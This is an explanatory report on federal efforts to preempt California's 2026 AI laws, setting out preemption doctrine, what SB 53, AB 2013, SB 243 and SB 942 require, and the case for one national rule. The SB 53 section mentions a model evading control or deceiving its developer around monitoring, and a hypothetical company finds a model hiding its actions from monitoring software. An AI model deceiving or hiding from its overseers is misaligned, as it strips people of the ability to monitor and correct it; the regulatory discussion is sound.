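# Federal pressure to override California's 2026 AI laws

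## The dispute and the legal terms it depends on

California and the federal government disagree over who may regulate artificial intelligence. Several California AI laws took effect on 1 January 2026. The most prominent is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which covers the safety practices of companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to publish a summary of their training data. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. President Donald Trump and some members of Congress prefer a single national policy, and since 2025 they have tried in several ways to stop states from making or enforcing laws like these.

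As of early December 2026, all three laws are in force and no federal statute overrides them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main federal attempts of the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute."

Congress had already declined twice to block state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed barring states from enforcing them for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal almost unanimously that July, and lawmakers later left similar language out of the annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). The administration then turned to an executive order. A draft leaked on 20 November 2025 and the plan seemed to stall, according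 to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), but Trump signed an order three weeks later.

Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, and 38 states adopted at least one, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Six months after the order, Levy's Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were legislating more than before, though on narrower subjects. Lawmakers had mostly dropped the sweeping bills that their own governors considered too hard on the industry.

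Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November and will control the new Congress, which sits from January 2027. Bracy reported the wins the day after the vote in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Trump can still veto any AI legislation, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. A federal statute will therefore need Democratic votes and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

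These are the main events since SB 53 became law, with most of the 2026 dates from Broadband Breakfast:

- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, "the December 2025 order", directed against state AI laws.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53, AB 2013 and SB 243 take effect.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
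- 14 May 2026: Colorado's governor signs a lighter replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a draft bill overriding some state AI laws.
- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, seeks comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules.
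- July 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and others introduce a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan calls for a federal standard that leaves stricter state laws standing.

California matters most among the states because many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are headquartered there. Its rules also tend to shape conduct elsewhere, and federal drafters have borrowed from them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described the June draft as a way to "federalize" SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

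### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them. Under the clause, federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. To decide whether a federal statute conflicts with a state law, courts ask what Congress intended.

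The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) uses the term express preemption for cases where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, prohibited states from enforcing laws relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. When state attorneys general later tried to use their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the Act barred them from doing so.

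Congress can also displace state law without such a clause. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that states have no room to add anything. LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* gives immigration law as an example, though the Supreme Court has upheld some state laws that touch on immigration. The registration of foreign nationals is a clearer example. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to fail to carry federal registration papers. Federal law already punished the same conduct, but states may not regulate an occupied field even with rules that match the federal ones.

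Conflict preemption requires an actual conflict between federal and state law, and courts recognize two kinds. One is impossibility, where nobody can obey both laws. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court gave the example of a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a California ban on selling those with less than 8%. The actual federal standard measured ripeness differently, and Florida's growers could meet California's oil requirement by leaving the fruit on the tree longer, so the Court held that federal law did not preempt California's.

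In the other sort of conflict, called an obstacle, a person could obey both laws, but the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. In the Arizona case, Congress had chosen to penalize employers who hire unauthorized workers, and Arizona made it a crime for the workers themselves to take or seek the jobs. As the law firm Bona Law summarizes the decision, the Court found the state law "an obstacle to the regulatory system Congress chose." Obstacle arguments are harder to predict than arguments that no one can obey both laws, because they depend on how a judge describes the federal purpose. A judge who thinks Congress wanted a minimum level of safety will see no obstacle in a stricter state rule, but a judge who thinks Congress was balancing safety against cost will see the same rule as interference.

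In areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as health and safety, courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless its purpose was clear. LegiSource overstates this protection when it says that courts will strike down a law in such an area only if Congress wrote an express clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued under local injury law, arguing that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Injury law is one of the most traditional state subjects, and the federal car safety statute even preserved lawsuits of this general type. The Court still blocked the suit as an obstacle to federal policy, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

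*Geier* also matters for drafting AI bills. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists state laws that a federal statute leaves in place. A short guide from Duke University (2022) points out that the clause's effect depends heavily on its exact words. After *Geier*, opponents of a particular state law can still argue that it obstructs the federal scheme, even if the statute has a savings clause. A statute can also displace state laws that its express preemption clause does not cover. Both sides in the AI dispute therefore have reason to contest the exact wording of a bill.

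All of these doctrines need some federal law to work with, and on AI there is not much. In March 2026 Ropes & Gray found no significant federal legislation or regulation of AI to match the administration's policy announcements. Congress has passed no express clause overriding California's laws, and a claim that federal law occupies the field is hard to make when the field is nearly empty. That leaves arguments from conflict with older, general federal statutes. (A state law can also fall because it violates the Constitution directly, for instance by restricting speech. Those challenges do not depend on preemption.)

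### Why an executive order does not displace state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. Federal agencies' regulations can also override state law, but only where Congress has given the agency power to make them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It is not a statute, and it cannot give an agency power that Congress has withheld.

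Farmer, in *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, describes the December 2025 order as an exercise of the president's authority to direct federal agencies, and therefore a different legal mechanism from the moratorium that Congress rejected. One of its instructions was for the attorney general to set up a unit to challenge state AI laws in court. A judge hearing one of those challenges would still have to decide whether the Constitution or a federal statute overrides the state law. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, written for insurance agents, says that the order, unlike a statute, does not invalidate any state law, give the Justice Department new powers or make state requirements easier to attack.

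The order's own text also suggests that it cannot forbid state laws by itself, since it leaves that to a future national framework. That framework "must forbid State laws that conflict with the policy set forth" in the order, in a passage that Sehgal (2026) quoted to Vermont's legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation*. Sehgal also told them that courts can review whether an executive order is a constitutional use of the president's authority.

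Both opponents of the order and lawyers who advise business doubt that the executive branch can broadly override state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days of the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. His view is unsurprising, since EPIC has opposed every federal move on the subject. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which has less of a stake in defending state regulation, also concluded in *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* that the agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption. It advised companies to plan to keep complying with state AI laws.

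The FTC's July 2026 proposal has a somewhat stronger legal basis, at least in form, because it relies on existing federal law. The proposed statement, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, treats state laws such as Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. This is a conflict argument of the kind described above. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and a court may interpret the law differently.

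The order does not displace any state law, but it can still put pressure on states because lawsuits are expensive to defend and the order puts some federal broadband money at risk for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. Colorado repealed and rewrote its AI Act while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were challenging it in court. No judge had ruled, and federal law had not displaced the act. It is difficult to tell how much the lawsuits influenced the repeal, since Colorado's legislators had been revising the law before the Justice Department got involved.

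### Moratorium, floor and ceiling

If Congress passes a statute, its effect on state AI laws will depend largely on which of three designs it uses. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not federal rules replace them. A federal floor sets a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws in force. A federal ceiling sets a standard that states may not exceed.

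Suppose a state requires AI companies to report a serious incident within 15 days, and a federal law requires them to report it to a federal agency within 30 days.

| Federal design | The state's 15-day rule | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with the federal rule | The state cannot enforce it while the ban lasts | Report to the federal agency by day 30 |
| Moratorium without the federal rule | The state cannot enforce it while the ban lasts | Nothing |
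| Floor | Stays in force, because it is stricter | Report to the state by day 15 and to the federal agency by day 30 |
| Ceiling | Gives way, because it is stricter | Report to the federal agency by day 30 |

A ceiling and a moratorium with a federal rule have the same effect on the company at first. But a ceiling stays until Congress changes it, while a moratorium expires, and the state can then enforce its 15-day rule again unless Congress has acted in the meantime. A ceiling also restricts states only where a federal standard exists, while a broad moratorium would stop them from regulating other matters too. Under a simple ceiling, the state could also replace its rule with a 30-day rule of its own and enforce it alongside the federal one.

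Bills can mix these designs. The June 2026 draft combined federal rules for developers with a three-year limit on preemption, a feature more typical of a moratorium (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte has presented the later FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and his office promised "a uniform national standard" on catastrophic risk in its announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Trahan, his cosponsor, called in November for "floor preemption," which would let states go further. A floor would not give companies full uniformity, because their deadlines might still depend on the state.

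Congress might also set the 30-day deadline and write nothing about state law. Like the Florida avocado growers, the company could then obey both laws. It could report to everyone within 15 days, so an impossibility argument would fail. It would have to argue instead that the shorter deadline was an obstacle, perhaps because Congress had chosen 30 days to give engineers time to find out what went wrong.

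A federal floor requires somebody to decide which law is stricter, which can be difficult. If all else is equal, a 15-day deadline is clearly stricter than a 30-day one. But if the state's 15-day rule applied only to incidents in which someone was hurt, while the federal 30-day rule also covered near misses, the state rule would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Broadband Breakfast lists who would judge whether a state law is "more protective" among the questions still open as the new Congress approaches.

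## What the California laws require

The four main California laws mostly require companies to publish or report information. They also place some limits on chatbot behavior, but none requires a company to get state permission before releasing a model.

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. SB 53 is the legislature's attempt to put those recommendations into law. It is "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch," according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

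### Who must comply with SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which the act's final text (available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would take 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, about 58 days to reach that number. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train crosses the threshold if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it.

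The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts too, whatever its source, so a small AI lab that belongs to a big retailer could qualify.

The threshold is based on how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. A developer with a more efficient training method could reach the same capabilities and stay below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies might also pose catastrophic risks one day and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that.

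### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
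- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out many serious harms. A product that injured hundreds of people one at a time would not meet it, because no single incident would be large enough. The act also excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

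A "critical safety incident" is something that has already happened. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.)
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
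- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If a thief copies a model's weights, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft until it leads to an injury, a death or a catastrophe. That is surprisingly late for an early-warning system, since the state might be able to do more about stolen weights before anyone uses them.

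### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally.

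The company decides most of the framework's content. For example, it must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but the act sets no minimum amount of evaluation. California can penalize a company that doesn't follow its published framework, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The act partly counters that incentive by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public can see when it weakens its commitments. The company must also review the framework at least once a year.

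Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all of this in the system card or model card that many already publish with a new model.

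A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and internal use alone does not trigger a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

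All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office runs an online portal for these reports, which is open to the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents without identifying the companies.

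Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must generally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

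SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The act does not mention journalists. Other employees, such as a salesperson who overhears something alarming, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

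An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

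Breaking the publication and reporting rules carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. Their employees can still sue over retaliation.

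### What SB 53 says about federal law

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that companies can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rule. The federal document must be aimed at catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, but it does not need to require reports to California. Once a company tells the office that it has chosen this option, it satisfies the state rule by meeting the federal standard.

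If the company then falls short of the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. Guidance documents are usually voluntary, but a developer that opted to follow federal guidance would make it binding on itself under California law until it withdrew its choice.

The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so a company that used it would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports and protect whistleblowers. The office may choose whether to designate a federal standard, and it must withdraw a designation if the standard no longer qualifies. A federal rule with a 30-day deadline might well not qualify, since California's is 15 days, though the word "substantially" gives the office some room to accept it.

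A separate clause says that the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." This adds little to the Supremacy Clause, because it does not define preemption and a court would still have to find a federal law that overrides the act. The words "to the extent" still help California, especially because another clause keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it. If Congress displaced only the incident-reporting rule, for example, the other duties would remain.

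The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. For example, if a defense contract prohibited a developer from disclosing a certain kind of incident, the developer would probably not have to report it to California. The executive branch can therefore limit SB 53 slightly without Congress, but only if a developer agrees.

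California's SB 53 itself preempts any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### AB 2013 and training data

AB 2013 applies to many more companies than SB 53 because it has no computing or revenue threshold. It covers anyone who makes a generative AI system or service publicly available to Californians, free or paid, if they released or substantially modified it on or after 1 January 2022. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* notes that a company can count as a "developer" if it substantially modifies someone else's system, so a shop that adapts a model to run its shopping assistant might have to comply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2024 analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)*, describes an earlier, broader version of the bill that covered AI systems in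 general.

The developer must post documentation on its website, including a high-level summary of the datasets that it used. The summary has to cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
- how many data points they contain, which the developer can give as a range or an estimate;
- what types of data points they contain;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
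- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
- whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why;
- when the data were collected, and whether collection is continuing;
- when the developer first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

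Documentation for existing systems had to be online by 1 January 2026. For a new system or a substantial modification, it must be online before the public gets access. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and national security systems available only to a federal entity.

According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the legislature wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems. It is unclear how much detail they will get. Parker, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own. One developer might list its major datasets by name, while another might write that it used "publicly available internet data" and argue that this counts as a source.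 Enforcement would most likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices.

AB 2013 also has no exception for trade secrets, unlike SB 53. This is one reason xAI has sued to block AB 2013.

### SB 243 and companion chatbots

SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions. The law exempts customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

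The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets out three duties toward all users. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose clearly that it is AI. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Finally, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

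The operator has further duties to users it knows are minors. It must tell them that the chatbot is AI, even if nobody would be misled, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, it has little reason to find out users' ages.

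People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, along with attorney's fees and a court order to stop the violation. The minimum matters because the harm from a missing disclosure, for example, can be hard to value in dollars, and because small sums can add up quickly if many users sue together.

SB 243's requirements, except for annual reporting, have applied since 1 January 2026, as the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* shows. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the law's effective date as 1 July 2027, which is when operators must start reporting annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, so operators need to have been counting them in 2026.

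California has already replaced part of SB 243. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* replaces the three rules for known minors with a much longer set. Operators will have to determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. By default, children will be limited to chatting for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these settings. Operators will also have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious.

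If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. An operator that provides the crisis line does not have to notify a parent, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

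The old rules for users known to be minors end on 1 January 2027, when Adam's Law takes effect, but most of the new ones do not apply until 1 July. For example, California will have no specific requirement for break reminders during those six months. The general disclosure and self-harm rules will stay in force throughout.

Adam's Law also changes who can enforce the rules for children. Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but the new law does not give them SB 243's $1,000 minimum. The new law's clause on federal law is narrower than SB 53's. It only excuses operators from doing anything that violates federal law, so it covers cases where complying with both state and federal law is impossible, but not cases where state law is an obstacle to federal goals.

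### SB 942 and other laws that began in 2026

SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act*, is meant to help people recognize AI-generated images, video and audio. It does not cover text. A provider must put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the content its system creates and offer users the option of a visible label. It must also provide a free tool for checking whether its system made a given file. The 2024 act set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

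SB 942 was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August. AB 853 also set duties to begin in 2027 for large online platforms and sites that host AI models, and in 2028 for makers of cameras and other recording devices. At first the law applied only to providers with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Newsom signed another amendment, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 drops the one-million threshold and rewrites the rules on detection and hidden marks. Small providers that were exempt in August may therefore have had to comply by October.

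Several narrower laws took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 316 bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 621 strengthens the remedies against deepfake pornography. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) covers both laws. AB 325 extends antitrust law to some uses of pricing algorithms and, by the law firm Pillsbury's count, creates two new offenses. AB 489 prohibits AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. SB 524 requires police officers to disclose when they used AI to write a report.

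### One company's year

Larkspur is an imaginary San Francisco company that earned $2 billion in 2025. It has a model above the 10^26 threshold and a companion chatbot that runs on it. The chatbot can also make images and has five million monthly users, some of whom Larkspur knows are minors. On 3 June 2026 Larkspur's engineers discover that a model in internal use has been hiding its actions from their monitoring software, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Larkspur releases a new model in April and changes its safety framework in September.

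| Law | When in 2026 | What Larkspur must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | All year | Publish its framework, comply with it and review it at least once |
| SB 53 | Every three months | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| SB 53 | By the April release | Publish a transparency report with its risk assessments and their results |
| SB 53 | By 18 June | Report the incident that it discovered on 3 June |
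| SB 53 | Within 30 days of the September change | Publish the new framework and a justification |
| SB 53 | All year | Run an anonymous reporting channel and inform safety staff of their rights |
| AB 2013 | By 1 January | Post training data summaries for systems released since 2022 |
| AB 2013 | Before the April release | Post a summary for the new system |
| SB 243 | All year | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled, warn that it may not suit some minors, and maintain and publish a self-harm protocol |
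| SB 243 | All year, for known minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take breaks and take measures against sexual content |
| SB 942 | From 2 August | Mark AI-generated images, offer a visible label and provide a free detection tool |

If Larkspur reported the June incident late, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. If it had no self-harm protocol, an injured user could sue for at least $1,000 without waiting for the state to act.

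If Larkspur's revenue were $400 million instead of $2 billion, SB 53 would not require it to publish a framework, send summaries about internal use or run an anonymous channel. It would still have to report the incident, but its April report could leave out the risk assessments. Its duties under the other three laws would be the same.

In 2027 most of the new work would come from the chatbot. In January, Larkspur would have to start checking ages or prepare to treat all users as children. From July it would have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and send the Office of Suicide Prevention its first annual report. An independent auditor would have to review its child safety measures by the start of 2029, but with revenue below $500 million, Larkspur could put off the audit until 2032.

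## The case for one national rule

Trump declared in November 2025 that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. His most prominent allies on the issue are David Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups. Sacks was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. They all want the federal government to set AI policy instead of the states, but they disagree about how much it should regulate.

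Their case has five main premises. Some support a national rule, while others only support having fewer rules.

| Premise | What it supports, if true |
|---|---|
| AI services cross state lines by nature | A national rule |
| Fifty sets of rules are expensive, especially for small firms | A national rule, or fewer state rules |
| California ends up legislating for the whole country | A national rule |
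| Rules that slow American developers help China | Fewer or lighter rules |
| Some state rules make models less truthful | Fewer rules of that kind |

### Commerce between states

Three days before Trump signed the December 2025 order, Sacks wrote on X that if a company develops a model in one state, trains it in another, runs it in a third and delivers it over national networks, "that is clearly interstate commerce." He added that the Constitution's framers meant the federal government to regulate such activity. The conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes the post. The libertarian Cato Institute also calls AI "an inherently federal issue."

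The same reasoning would cover most things that people buy. Food and cars also cross state lines, and states still apply safety and consumer protection laws to them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made this objection when he called safety rules "a core pillar of state law for decades" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce does not by itself show that states must wait until Congress acts.

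Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a narrower case for a national rule in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for a16z. They want Congress to regulate how companies develop models, and states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. A developer typically trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so one state's rule about training affects users in every state. A rule against using AI to defraud Californians has much less effect elsewhere.

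Under this division, Congress would take over the subjects of SB 53 and AB 2013, while California could probably keep much of SB 243. Sacks also said states could still regulate child safety. The division is not always clear, though, because a company might have to retrain its model to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

Another argument for a national rule is that the federal government has more relevant expertise. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, contends that states are poorly equipped to regulate AI where it involves national security, and notes that eight Democratic members of Congress urged Newsom to veto a California AI bill. Expertise seems a better reason for a national rule than the fact that AI crosses state lines, because federal agencies have classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons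 that a state emergency office lacks. SB 53 leaves some room for federal expertise by allowing the office to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's.

### Fifty sets of rules and small firms

When he signed the order, Trump said companies could not operate "if they had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*). None of the four main California laws requires approval. Sacks was more accurate when he said that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would make compliance hard for startups (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California*, 2025).

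Sacks cited more than 1,200 state bills and over 100 enacted laws as evidence of a patchwork, and Webull repeats those figures. The number of bills is a poor measure of compliance costs, because most failed. Some of the laws that passed are not aimed mainly at AI companies. California's SB 524, for example, is mostly about how police officers write reports.

Cruz has complained of "often-conflicting" state regulations, but his September 2025 statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, gives no example of two laws that a company cannot obey at the same time. Many differences are only inconvenient. A company that faces two reporting deadlines, for example, can satisfy both by meeting the earlier one.

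Complying with different state laws costs money, and much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the company. If tracking and following state AI laws costs $500,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a startup that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% for a company that earns $5 billion. Perault and Ramaswamy note that startups often have no general counsel, let alone a policy team. Developers who release their models openly also cannot easily avoid a strict state, because anyone can download the model and use it there.

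Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law took effect, while large companies' fell by less than 5%. But that law applies across the European Union, so if the study is right, heavy rules can hurt small firms even when the rules are uniform. This is a stronger argument for lighter regulation than for a single national standard.

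Sacks argued on a podcast that state AI laws hurt startups, citing recent legislation in California and Colorado. MeriTalk identifies the California law as SB 53. That law is a poor example because it covers only frontier developers and exempts the smaller ones from its most demanding duties. A startup that pays to use another company's model in its app has no duties under it.

Supporters of a national rule can reply that they are worried about all state AI laws together. They have a stronger case against AB 2013, which has no size threshold, and against SB 942, which lost its threshold in September 2026. SB 243 also covers small firms, but Sacks and a16z would let states regulate much of what it covers.

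It is hard to say how large the burden is. a16z itself acknowledges that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs of state AI laws against their benefits. Like startups, OpenAI and Google also asked for relief, leading months of lobbying alongside a16z before the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

### California as the national legislator

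Perault and Ramaswamy warn that, without limits on state power, a few large states could determine which products companies offer nationally. Their example is AB 1018, a 2025 California proposal that would have made developers test whether their systems disadvantaged particular groups. The bill was not explicitly limited to models developed or sold in California, so a developer in Washington State with no business in California might have been liable.

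To win over Republicans who wanted their own states to regulate AI, Sacks argued that conservative states' laws against political bias would have "limited effectiveness" while California had "the most market power." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a related constitutional argument in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, urging Congress to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond the states that adopt them.

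If companies follow California's AI rules everywhere, people in Ohio are affected by rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. This is a good argument for a national rule, because they do vote for members of Congress. However, it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that companies face fifty different regimes, since companies that follow California's rules everywhere already have something close to a single standard. The two complaints are compatible only if California sets the rules on some matters and other states add different requirements.

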